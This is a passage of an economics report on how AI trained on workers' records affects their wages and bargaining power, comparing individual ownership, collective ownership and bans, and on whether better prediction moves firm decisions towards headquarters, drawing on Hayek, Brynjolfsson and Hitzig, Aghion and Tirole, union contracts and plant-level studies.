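A ban protects the wage but gives up the extra 20 that the better AI would have produced in each post. Collective ownership lets the workers share that gain, and the firm makes 60 on each post instead of 50. Even with the weaker AI, executives might prefer to let a union own the records. Over the two years they would make 100 per worker under collective ownership, compared with 95 if they owned the records and the workers hid what they knew.

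The one clear advantage of individual ownership over the current position is that a worker who can sell her records has no reason to spoil them, so she uses everything she knows. But the table shows that she may earn no more for it than a worker with no rights.

Suppose two support agents, Ana and Ben, know the same things and have interchangeable transcripts. Either set is enough to train an AI that can produce 60 in value in a vacant post, and the second set adds nothing. When Ana names a price, the firm expects to have Ben's transcripts anyway, so it gains nothing by buying hers. Her half of that gain is therefore zero, and so is Ben's, for the same reason. Either could ask for a good price if the other refused to sell, but neither can count on that.

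Their wages fall as well. If Ana leaves, the firm still has an AI trained on Ben's transcripts, so the gain from employing her is 40 and she earns 20. Each worker's sale has cut the other's wage.

With exactly two workers, the loss to each is limited. If the firm hired only Ben this year, it would have only his transcripts, and he could hold out for 50 next year. Hiring Ana as well lowers his wage next year to 20, saving the firm 30. She can claim half of that saving in this year's wage, which rises to 65, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. Each then gets 85 over the two years, against 100 without the AI. With three or more workers, no single hire lowers the others' wages next year, so each worker gets 70 over the two years, the same as the workers who had no rights and didn't know about the training.

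Workers can still be paid something for transcripts that only partly overlap. If either set alone gets the AI to 60 and both together get it to 70, each set adds 10 to the other, so Ana and Ben bargain over 20 of the 70. Cullen and colleagues prove that, in general, when records can partly replace one another, the amounts that individual workers add never sum to more than the value of the whole, and usually sum to less.

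The 2025 draft contains only suggestive evidence that people understand this competition once somebody points it out. The researchers asked participants how much they would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey whose answers would train an AI. Informed participants asked for $13 more than the control group, but the difference shrank to $4 when the researchers added that they might use other people's answers if the price was too high. The estimates are imprecise.

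Individual ownership was nonetheless the most popular of the three alternatives. Cullen and colleagues report support for it as about 70% in their text but 64% in the accompanying chart. Collective ownership and restrictions on training each had about 46% support. Workers may find it easier to imagine being paid for their own records than losing pay because of a colleague's. Most of them wouldn't have accepted a pay cut to get a rule they favoured.

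### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The case for collective ownership assumes that the firm has nothing to fall back on if talks with the union fail, because an AI trained on none of the workers' records is worth nothing. This was a strong assumption in 2025, and it becomes less realistic as general models improve. Suppose a firm can already get 40 from a vacant post by using a general model bought from a supplier, and the workers' records would raise that to 60. A union that withholds every record can then secure (100 − 40) / 2 = 30 for each member. This is more than the 20 they would get by bargaining alone, but well short of the 50 they would get if AI were worth nothing without their records. Cullen and colleagues expect records from skilled workers to remain valuable because general models lack knowledge of particular firms and clients. The value that records add will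 vary from job to job and will limit what a union can gain by withholding them.

The theory also includes only one employer. Suppose Ana could earn 30 elsewhere. She would earn 65 without the AI and 35 with it, so the second employer doesn't reduce her loss, but it does guarantee that she earns at least 30. That guarantee weakens if the second employer gets the same AI.

Competition between workers at different firms raises a larger problem for collective ownership, because a union at one firm can't stop similar workers elsewhere from selling similar material. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers and creative professionals face this problem because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The paper proposes that they bargain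 with AI companies through organizations that represent a whole industry or sector. But antitrust law may treat an agreement among independent sellers as price-fixing, so the paper asks competition authorities to say which joint arrangements they will allow. The sellers would also have to keep AI companies from scraping the same material from the web for free.

Suppose instead that the records can't replace one another, and the AI is useless unless it learns from both a mechanic and an electrician. Either of them can then block it by refusing to sell, so both keep their 50 without a union. Individual ownership therefore helps specialists whose cases nobody else has handled, but does little for the many people who do much the same work as their colleagues.

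Unions include both skilled workers and novices, and Cullen and colleagues concede that this could cause friction. In customer support, for example, novices gain most from an assistant trained on the best agents' conversations. A union with a novice majority might license those conversations cheaply, and the best agents might respond by leaving or holding back, which collective ownership was supposed to prevent.

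A company can hardly remove one worker's contribution from a trained model, so an individual right to refuse is of little use unless she can exercise it before training begins. A group may be better placed, because a union could demand that the company delete a whole adapter (a small add-on to a model) if it was trained only on the members' work. For records not yet used in training, Ekelhart and colleagues suggest a store, separate from client files, that workers control themselves or govern jointly with the employer.

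Most firms will also rent the AI from a supplier, and the form of the fee affects the wage. If the supplier charges 20 only when the AI fills a post, the firm's fallback drops from 60 to 40 and the worker earns 30 instead of 20. If the firm pays a flat subscription whether or not it uses the AI, the fee doesn't affect the bargain, so she still earns 20, and part of what she lost goes to the supplier. Tholen's *From human capital to asset ownership* similarly describes AI as an asset whose returns come from controlling who has access to it.

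### What unions have won so far

The contracts American unions have signed offer much less than collective ownership. In the 2023 Hollywood negotiations, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, told its members that it couldn't get an outright ban on AI training, and that none of the guilds had won a requirement of express consent. The Writers Guild had only reserved the right to argue that its contract or other law prohibited training on its members' scripts. Cullen and colleagues, however, describe the actors' 2023 contract as barring studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent. The accounts may refer to different things, since an avatar that imitates one identifiable actor raises different issues from a model trained on thousands of performances.

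The writers gained a little more in 2026. Studios must now notify the Guild when they license writers' work for AI training, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, which called the contract fairly light on AI. Members approved it with 90.38% in favor (WGA, 2026). Notice has some value in bargaining, because a union can't object to a deal it hasn't heard about. But it is far weaker than a right to block the deal, and only that right would remove the firm's fallback.

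Unions have had more success with limits on how employers may use AI. Such a limit directly lowers α in the wage formula. If a contract stops an employer from filling a vacant post with AI, the employer has no fallback, however good the AI is and whoever owns the data. The seven union members at a Solid State Books shop in Washington, D.C., obtained such a clause in 2026. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* describes it as allowing AI to enhance the members' work but not to replace or displace human labour.

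The actors' 2026 contract works in a similar way. A synthetic performer is a character created by generative AI without copying any particular actor. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union, bargain with it and prove that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If the producer and the union can't agree, the union may go to arbitration and seek damages that can exceed what a human actor would have earned. This makes replacing an actor more expensive and less predictable, though the added expense is unclear because the two sides never agreed on what counts as significant additional value.

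These clauses are easier to enforce than rules about data, because a union can see a synthetic actor on screen more easily than it can discover what went into a training set. But they bind only the employers who signed. A studio outside the agreement could use a model trained on the same performances, and the actors would have no contract to enforce against it.

The newspaper company McClatchy fed reporters' articles into a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to rewrite them for different lengths and audiences. A reporter at the Tacoma News Tribune recognized one of the rewrites as a colleague's feature about a man and his dog, now without the colleague's style or byline. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* reports that her union, the NewsGuild, made AI policy a centrepiece of its contract campaign. The tool can reuse an article without being trained on it, so a contract clause that covered only training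 data would not have helped her colleague.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a set of federal policy proposals from November 2026, cites limits on surveillance and protections against displacement as examples of what unions have already secured. A limit on surveillance can also restrict training, because a firm can't train a model on work it never recorded. The writers' contract runs until May 2030, and by then the studios will have four more years of scripts to license.

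## In theory, does better prediction move decisions towards headquarters?

A worker whose records train a model may lose pay but keep authority over the same decisions. Headquarters has a reason to take over a decision only if it can now make it at least as well. Economists have long argued that it usually can't, because the people closest to the work know things that headquarters cannot find out.

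### Hayek and the "man on the spot"

The argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was attacking proposals to plan whole economies from the centre. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he observed that much useful knowledge is specific to a time and place rather than scientific or general. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. A central board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that such decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

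But the man on the spot knows little about what is happening elsewhere. Hayek therefore thought society could either give one authority everyone's knowledge or give each person the extra information they need to fit their plans to other people's. Prices provide that extra information. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and thousands of users cut back without knowing why.

A firm's headquarters acts like a small central planner, often without prices to guide it. Machine learning could help with both of Hayek's methods. A model can learn from individual sales records without anyone averaging them first, so more local knowledge can reach the centre. It can also give shop managers forecasts on their phones that once required a head-office department. Much of the disagreement among economists is about which effect will be larger.

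### Two cafés and a headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most developed case that better prediction moves decisions towards headquarters. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a franchise. The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as a manager learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something together and divide the proceeds.

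Ownership matters because it determines each party's outside option. If talks break down, a manager who owns her café can carry on alone, while one who doesn't is left with nothing. Because people must share the gains from their effort, they tend to put in less than would be best for the group. The most efficient form of ownership is therefore the one that most encourages effort.

The model divides the proceeds by a standard rule called the Shapley value. Imagine the three parties arriving in random order, each collecting whatever their arrival adds, and average this over all six possible orders. The managers can't team up without headquarters. In half of the orders a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone. In one order out of six she joins headquarters before the other manager has arrived. In the other two she arrives last and completes the group. Her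 reward for an extra hour of effort is therefore

½ × (what the hour adds when she is alone) + ⅙ × (what it adds with headquarters only) + ⅓ × (what it adds with everyone)

The last term is the same whoever owns the cafés, so only the other two affect the comparison.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig summarize the situation with two numbers. The first, α (alpha), is how much a manager can achieve alone, as a share of what she achieves with headquarters. The second, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés. As an invented example, suppose an hour of her effort adds €60 when she and headquarters run only her café. If α is 0.2, the same hour adds €12 when she is alone. If λ is 2, it adds €120 when headquarters can coordinate both cafés.

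Suppose first that the managers' knowledge is inalienable and that a café is worthless without it. Even if headquarters owns both buildings, it can't use the second café until that café's manager arrives, so there is nothing to coordinate. The first manager's hour adds €60, and her reward from the two terms that matter is €60/6 = €10. If she owned her café, she would also get half of €12, for a total of €16. Headquarters has the same incentives whether or not it owns the cafés, because it can't use them without the managers' knowledge. Local ownership therefore produces a higher total surplus, so this argument from incentives reaches the same conclusion as Hayek.

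Now suppose a model has learned what the managers know, so that whoever buys a café also gets the knowledge. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them even when only one manager is present. Her hour then adds €120, and her reward is 120/6 = €20. Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort, because it could earn something even if both managers left.

| Manager's reward for an extra hour | She owns her café | Headquarters owns both |
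|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays with the managers | €16 | €10 |
| Knowledge can be transferred | €16 | €20 |

More generally, central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying through by six gives the condition

λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, coordination must make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Transferable knowledge doesn't by itself favour the centre. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's 2025 slides, also titled *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, present a simpler version of the model with one headquarters, one local entrepreneur and no gain from coordination. In that version, transferable knowledge makes central ownership possible, but the better owner is whichever party would add more value through extra effort if it owned everything. The push towards the centre in the fuller model comes from λ.

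### How many cafés can headquarters handle?

Hayek's other objection to central planning was that no single mind could process all the relevant knowledge even if it had it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this with a firm of N similar managers whose headquarters can process only K of their cafés at a time. Central ownership then produces a higher surplus if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two managers, and headquarters able to handle both cafés, this condition is the same as the earlier one. With ten managers and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.49 if headquarters can handle only five cafés. If AI allows headquarters to handle all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24.

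Much of that fall depends on the formula's assumption that a manager's work with headquarters is worth nothing in a café that headquarters owns but can't attend to. If such a café ran normally but without the gain from coordination, the threshold with room for five would be 1.49, and doubling the capacity would lower it only to 1.24. Headquarters gains less from extra capacity when it can leave some of its cafés alone.

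### More for everyone, or more for headquarters?

Both formulas give sufficient conditions for a higher total surplus. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold, for example if headquarters' efforts matter much more than the managers'. We therefore can't infer from a falling threshold how many firms will change owners.

A higher surplus can still leave some parties worse off. Suppose headquarters and two managers together make €150 a day under local ownership. Either manager could make €20 alone or €60 with only headquarters. The Shapley value gives each of the three €50. Under central ownership, greater effort raises the total to €180, but headquarters could now make €90 alone and €120 with one manager. Each manager gets €25 and headquarters gets €130. The managers may be working harder than before, because an extra hour brings in more, but their share falls because they can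 no longer earn anything without headquarters.

In the model, the parties choose the form of ownership together at the start. Headquarters could therefore pay the managers to give up their cafés, and sharing the extra €30 a day could leave all three better off. An employee has nothing comparable to sell if the firm already owns both the café and the records.

"Headquarters" here means the executives who own the system. The model leaves out the staff who run the system, who might interpret it in their own interest, and any supplier who might raise its price. It also assumes that once the effort has been made, the parties always bargain their way to the best use of the cafés, so mistakes such as ordering too many croissants never happen. Ownership affects only how hard people work beforehand. Hayek worried that distant planners would make bad decisions, which the model captures only indirectly.

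Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write about "transformative AI", which they define as AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. They accept that weaker systems would leave gaps, such as rare cases with few records or a waiter's sense that a customer is annoyed, but they expect these gaps to shrink. They also expect some decisions to stay local because the law requires a licensed doctor or pilot, or because people want a human judge. They accept that local decision-making may also have an advantage in turbulent periods.

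### Knowledge can also leave headquarters

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied to the paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He accepts that AI could centralize power but describes three forces that could decentralize it.

Headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the routine of running an outlet is already written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, franchisees may gain rather than headquarters. A restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers without belonging to a chain.

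Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had allowed for this, writing that "the logic can run the other way" if the knowledge of headquarters becomes transferable. They still expect decisions to be centralised where cafés depend heavily on one another. So the disagreement is partly about which side holds more of the knowledge that AI can newly capture, which will differ from firm to firm. In the tobacco factories, the valuable knowledge was on the shop floor, while in a burger chain much of it is at head office.

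Goldfarb's second force is that AI may let one person do what used to take a department. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation challenge. In the café model, tools that help a manager most when she works alone raise α. If she could achieve 60% of the value alone instead of 20%, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat α as given, but a technology that raises both α and K could move decisions either towards headquarters or away from it.

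In their slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson respond "maybe" to the idea that AI empowers the edges as much as the centre, then present evidence that single AI agents beat complicated teams of agents. This evidence doesn't really answer Goldfarb's point, because a single strong agent could work for a café owner just as well as for a chain.

The third force is the spread of access. Goldfarb notes that over 90% of large US establishments were using the internet for basic services by 2000, and that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. He sees no particular reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper why more powerful AI should spread less widely. His own conclusion, however, depends on competition between AI developers and on rules that permit open models. In Goldfarb's version, thousands of small users run the models, and their suppliers can't dictate terms because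 the users can switch.

He also argues that coordination doesn't require a common owner. Amazon's marketplace and the online-shop platform Shopify handle payments and logistics for millions of sellers, who still decide what to sell. This is a good objection to the café model, in which only a headquarters that owns the cafés can realize λ. But the sellers still depend on a platform they don't control. Goldfarb also sees risks in decentralization, since cheap and capable tools help people who launch cyberattacks or spread misinformation too.

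The two sides interpret in opposite ways a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that one person with AI will run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as centralization, presumably because one person would decide everything. Goldfarb thinks it could be radical decentralization, because one person could compete with a large corporation.

### Why a well-informed boss may get less from her staff

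Most local managers are employees who never owned the café. For them, the relevant change is in whether their superiors let them decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this situation by distinguishing formal authority from real authority.

A boss and a subordinate are looking for a project, and each may or may not find out what the possible projects are worth. The boss has formal authority, so if she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he has real authority, because he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, since choosing blindly could be much worse. His favourite is usually decent for her, though not the best she could get.

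A subordinate benefits from looking for information only when his boss doesn't overrule him, so he has less reason to look when she is more likely to be informed herself.

In an example with invented numbers, the boss's favourite project is worth €100 to her, and her subordinate's is worth €90 to her on average. If she never learns anything herself, he finds a project 90% of the time, so she can expect 0.9 × 90 = €81. If a forecasting system lets her identify her favourite half the time, he cuts his effort in proportion and finds a project only 45% of the time. She can then expect €50 from the cases in which she is informed and about €20 from the rest. The total of €70 leaves her worse off than without the system, even before she pays for it. If the system informed her 90% of the time, he would almost stop looking, but she could expect about €91.

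How much a boss loses from being better informed depends on how strongly her subordinate's effort responds and how good his ideas are. If he would rarely have found anything, more information helps her from the start. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should keep a decision when she is already very well informed, since the subordinate's initiative then matters little. The risk is greatest when headquarters has a model good enough to discourage local managers but not to replace them.

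This suggests a different interpretation of K in the café model. For Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, a headquarters with too much to process only misses out on coordination. But Aghion and Tirole show that the ideal firm always gives a boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because her overload makes it believable that she won't interfere. If AI removed the overload, she would need another way to reassure her subordinates, such as a reputation for stepping in only on important matters.

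Their result applies to work in which somebody has to discover something, but not to embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance which action is wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. Better measurement can even strengthen a subordinate's position. If a boss can pay a subordinate according to results, the subordinate tries harder and the boss has less need to check his proposals. A model that estimated what a café should have earned last week, given the weather and the location, would help executives pay its manager this way. They could use much the same forecasts either to prescribe every batch of dough or to set a fair bonus and let the manager decide what to bake.

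Formal authority also affects what subordinates tell headquarters. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ a lot from his boss's will keep useful information from her if she can overrule him, but will share it if the decision is his. The previous section described how workers had reason to withhold information to protect their wages. In this model they have a reason even if their wages are fixed, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule them. If headquarters takes over decisions, its records may therefore become less complete.

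Executives who take decisions away from local managers may not end up making those decisions themselves. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to systems that propose options and frame the trade-offs between them. Managers may still sign off on every decision while real authority has moved elsewhere. A regional director who receives 500 ordering plans every morning will approve nearly all of them, just as an uninformed boss approves her subordinate's proposal. Real authority over those orders may then lie with the modelling staff who chose which options the system would show, or with the supplier that trained the system.

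The loss of initiative could also spread beyond a single firm. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people put less effort into learning when AI gives them good personal advice. If their effort responds strongly enough and the advice is accurate enough, the stock of general knowledge that people build up for one another eventually disappears. In that model, the best level of accuracy for society is below the maximum, whereas the boss in the example above did best with a system that was nearly always right. A firm may consider only its own results and ignore what its staff no longer learn.

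### When a forecast turns a rule into a decision

Prediction can also create decisions where there were none. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) starts from the fact that organizations often deal with uncertainty by following a rule, doing the same thing whatever happens. A good forecast makes it worthwhile to vary the action.

Suppose a café bakes a large batch every morning because 70% of days are busy. A batch of the right size earns €100 and one of the wrong size €60, so this rule earns €88 a day on average. A forecast that is right 90% of the time would raise this to €96. If paying attention to the forecast costs €3 a day, using it still earns €5 a day more than the rule.

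But the café may already have a way to cope with quiet days, such as selling yesterday's pastries at a discount. If that raises the earnings from a wrong batch to €90, the café earns €97 with the rule. With the forecast it would earn €99, or €96 after the cost of using it, so it is better off ignoring the forecast. Agrawal and colleagues argue that arrangements of this kind hold back the adoption of AI, and can hide the uncertainty so well that nobody notices there is anything to predict. A model will shift little power at first if it predicts something the organization has spent decades protecting itself against.

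When a forecast replaces a rule, somebody has to judge whether it is worse to run out of croissants or to throw them away. Headquarters made that judgment when the baking rule came from the franchise manual. Once the answer varies from day to day, the manager who knows her regular customers may have a claim to decide, or headquarters may assign one value to a disappointed customer for the whole chain and let the software calculate how many to bake. The forecast is compatible with either arrangement. This leaves a gap in arguments that go straight from better prediction to central control, because they depend on the assumption that whoever holds the data also makes the judgment.

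Coordination gives headquarters a stronger claim. Rules make an organization reliable because people can plan around colleagues who always do the same thing. If every café starts varying its orders with its own forecast, the central bakery will find it harder to supply the dough. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI can make coordination more difficult, and that firms will adopt it more readily where decision-makers can easily communicate. In the café model, this would suggest a higher λ. Better local predictions could therefore increase the demand for someone at the centre to reconcile them.

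### What happens when knowledge goes out of date

Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. A planner in an unchanging world could eventually learn everything they needed to know. The café model leaves out change, so the managers' knowledge only has to be captured once.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) treats the rate of change as central. It starts from an older theory in which firms grow until managing one more activity internally costs more than buying it from outside. AI lowers the cost of managing internally by improving reporting and supervision, which favours larger firms. It also lowers the cost of buying from outside by making specialists easier to find, connect and check, which favours smaller firms.

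Klein and Wieczorek argue that the balance depends on how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete. Knowledge is fairly stable in fields such as logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, so a large firm can codify it once and use it for years. In medicine, law, compliance and software, where knowledge changes faster, the firm would have to keep rebuilding its internal tools. An outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, and can update its product without waiting for the rest of a large firm. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect firms in slow-moving fields to consolidate and firms in fast-moving fields to break up into small specialists.

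The specialists would connect through shared technical standards. If ten services each need a custom link to every other, there are 45 links to maintain, but if all ten follow one standard, they need only ten connections. This saving lasts only if the combined work stays easy to check. When each specialist's output has to be consistent with everyone else's, as in a bank's central ledger, the number of pairs to check grows roughly with the square of the number of specialists, and a single integrated firm has the advantage again.

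The argument is plausible, but Klein and Wieczorek offer little evidence beyond anecdotes and leave a proper test to future work. They disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes an opposing effect that favors the largest firms. AI agents keep improving with more data, and a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. An outside specialist with hundreds of clients would have the same advantage, but only if those clients let it learn from their data.

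Even if Klein and Wieczorek are right, the local expert may gain nothing. A hospital that stops maintaining its own billing software and rents a specialist supplier's becomes smaller, but the supplier gets the decisions rather than the billing clerks. Klein and Wieczorek also expect a few very large companies to run the connections between all the small ones, and warn that the owner of a proprietary standard could become a gatekeeper. So control could move from headquarters to suppliers and end up more concentrated.

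### Where the models disagree

The disagreement is partly about words, because the models compare different things: Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's compares owners of assets, Aghion and Tirole's compares people with a say inside one firm, and Klein and Wieczorek's compares sizes of firms. Asset ownership, influence within a firm and firm size need not change together.

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show that AI can make firms more or less decentralized, depending on how capable it is. In their model, less knowledgeable people try to solve problems first and pass the hard ones up to more knowledgeable people. A firm is more decentralized, roughly, when its workers solve more problems without help. When AI can work independently at the level of an ordinary worker, the best problem-solvers move to supporting AI production and the best workers move into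 problem-solving, so firms become smaller and less decentralized. When AI reaches the level of an expert, people who used to solve other people's problems return to routine work with the knowledge they have, so firms become larger and more decentralized. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict larger firms, but with less autonomy for local managers.

The two models differ in who has the AI. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI at a market price, so nobody gains power by owning it. In the café model, whoever owns the captured knowledge can exclude everyone else. A chain that trains a model on its own sales records is closer to the café model, while a chain whose managers could each buy an equally good forecast from a supplier is closer to Ide and Talamàs, and to Goldfarb.

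The two theories also have different implications for a headquarters whose predictive model is good but not excellent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's threshold falls steadily as capacity grows, so every improvement strengthens the case for centralising decisions. If local initiative matters as much as it does in the example based on Aghion and Tirole, headquarters should not intervene unless it is nearly always well informed.

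The models differ less on tight interdependence. It raises λ in the café model and makes outside specialists harder to check in Klein and Wieczorek's, and in both it favours a single owner. When interdependence is weak, headquarters has little reason to step in, even if local knowledge is perfectly codified. If a stopped machine in one tobacco plant hardly affected the other 29, λ would be close to 1. A predictive model that captured everything the maintenance workers knew might then strengthen the shop head's position without making the monopoly's head office any more involved in repairs.

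## Have firms centralized decisions as prediction improved?

In the 1980s, some American retailers began using forecasts to run their shops from headquarters. Mrs. Fields Cookies had an expert system, a program that applies rules written in advance. It used live forecasts of customer traffic to tell each store manager when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, which varieties to push, and whether to call in extra staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, from 1987: "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." She added that the manager's job was to carry out the plan.

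In 1987 Walmart linked every store to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through the largest private satellite network in the country at the time, so head office could see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating replenishment orders for each store and sharing live sales data with manufacturers. Category managers at head office decided what each store would stock and in what quantities.

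In both companies, the executives and their head-office staff ran the system. Walmart fits the theory in the previous section better because its stores share warehouses, lorries and suppliers, which makes coordinating them valuable. A batch of cookies in one Mrs. Fields store hardly affects any other store. Mrs. Fields headquarters presumably took over decisions because it trusted its own methods more than the average manager's, a reason to centralize that the café model leaves out.

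Brynjolfsson and Hitzig picked these cases because the companies centralized, so the cases can't show how common centralization was. Fields's own account is also the only evidence of how closely her managers followed the plan.

### Databases and networks

Computers can inform both a store manager and her superiors. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) try to separate these two effects in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. In their model, as in Ide and Talamàs's, workers pass the problems they can't solve up to a manager, so a firm must choose between teaching workers more and using more of the manager's time.

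Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and takes two to a manager, who spends 5% of her day on each. She can supervise ten workers. A database that lets workers solve nine problems themselves halves the number of questions, so she can supervise twenty. Suppose the firm instead installs a network that cuts the time per question to 2.5% of her day. Questions now take so little of her time that the firm stops training workers for the harder problems, and they solve only six. Each worker takes up 4 × 2.5% = 10% of her day, so she still supervises ten, but the workers decide less than before.

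To test this, the researchers used a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without headquarters' approval. They also asked who really made the decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, launching a product, and sales and marketing. The researchers combined the four answers into a score for the plant manager's autonomy, then matched it to separate records of the technology each firm used.

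Plant managers scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that brings a firm's records of orders, stock, deliveries and machine failures into one system. They scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in firms with intranets, the private networks that connect a firm's sites. Software for computer-aided design and manufacturing had an effect similar to ERP's, but on production workers, who had more say over their tasks and pace. Plant managers in firms with this software also had more people reporting to them.

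These differences are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that a 20-percentage-point rise in ERP use would be associated with an increase in autonomy of about 0.04 standard deviations. They consider this substantial because it matches the effect of a 38% rise in the proportion of graduates.

The opposite signs make the result more convincing, because if modern, well-run firms simply delegated more and bought more technology of every kind, both technologies would have been associated with more autonomy. Bloom and colleagues also estimated ERP's effect using firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP has its headquarters. Firms farther away were less likely to adopt ERP, and distance should have little other connection with how a firm delegates. These estimates also suggested that ERP increased autonomy, but they were imprecise and implausibly large, so they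 are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

A predictive model can act like either technology. If a breakdown forecast appears on a shop head's phone, she has less need to ask anyone. If it appears on a screen at headquarters, an executive can send her an instruction. The theory implies that a model everyone can use makes local staff more independent, while one that only headquarters can use makes it easier for headquarters to answer their questions and gives the firm less reason to let them decide. The executives who buy the system usually decide who can use it.

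### Predictive analytics in American factories

*Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct test. It uses confidential US Census data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants. Predictive analytics here means using past data to estimate things like demand, defects and production time. Plants that used it more delegated fewer decisions to local managers and spent less on managers' pay. Their headquarters also had more control over which data the plants gathered.

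According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, headquarters took more control of hiring, promotion, pay, advertising, pricing and new products. Eva Labro's explanation is that the data gives headquarters "a substitute for the private informational advantage of the plant manager". This is almost exactly the hypothesis set out at the start of this report.

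Plants that used predictive analytics also had more accurate performance targets, and tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to them. Executives seem to have used better measurement to set tougher incentives in these plants while also taking over more of their decisions, although Aghion and Tirole's theory suggested that a boss who could pay for results might have less need to interfere.

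These results are hard to reconcile with those for ERP, because both studies asked about much the same decisions. One possible explanation is that ERP gave plant managers records that someone on site still had to interpret, whereas headquarters can act directly on a forecast. Another is that executives who already wanted tighter control may have bought analytics to get it. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, an earlier version of the Labro study, reports that headquarters decided which data to gather, which fits this explanation. Compared with other plants, the heaviest users of analytics also tended to be younger and in stable industries, with professional managers and better-educated workers.

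Executives have good reason to want such forecasts, no matter who acts on them. For *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) worked with the Census Bureau to survey more than 30,000 American plants. Plants that used predictive analytics had up to $918,000 more in sales than similar competitors. Either plant managers or head offices could have produced that gain by acting on good forecasts.

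### Fewer managers

Studies of AI adoption across whole firms mostly count managers and don't measure who makes decisions. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) covers publicly listed American firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. It measures each firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills, inferred from a large collection of résumés, and uses job titles and descriptions to sort employees into junior, middle and senior levels.

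For each additional standard deviation of growth in AI staff, the share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percentage points, and the middle and senior shares each fell by about 0.8 points. This shift is noticeable because the average firm's junior share hardly changed over the period. It remained after controlling for sales growth, and the shape of a firm's hierarchy in 2010 didn't predict how much it would invest in AI.

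Babina and colleagues interpret this flattening as a sign that AI gives junior employees more autonomy. The same firms also hired more educated people, which gives some support to that reading, since a firm may hire graduates because it wants them to solve more problems themselves. The share of employees without a college education fell by about 7 points for each standard deviation. But Labro and colleagues also found lower spending on managers in plants where headquarters had taken over decisions, so a fall in the number of managers is compatible with either more autonomy for junior employees or more centralization.

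Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, ten supervisors and one department head. It replaces the supervisors with software that sends unusual claims straight to the head. Three layers become two, and the head's span of control, the number of people who report directly to her, rises from 10 to 100. The clerks gain no new authority to approve claims. The organization chart would look the same if the software had instead helped the clerks settle unusual claims themselves.

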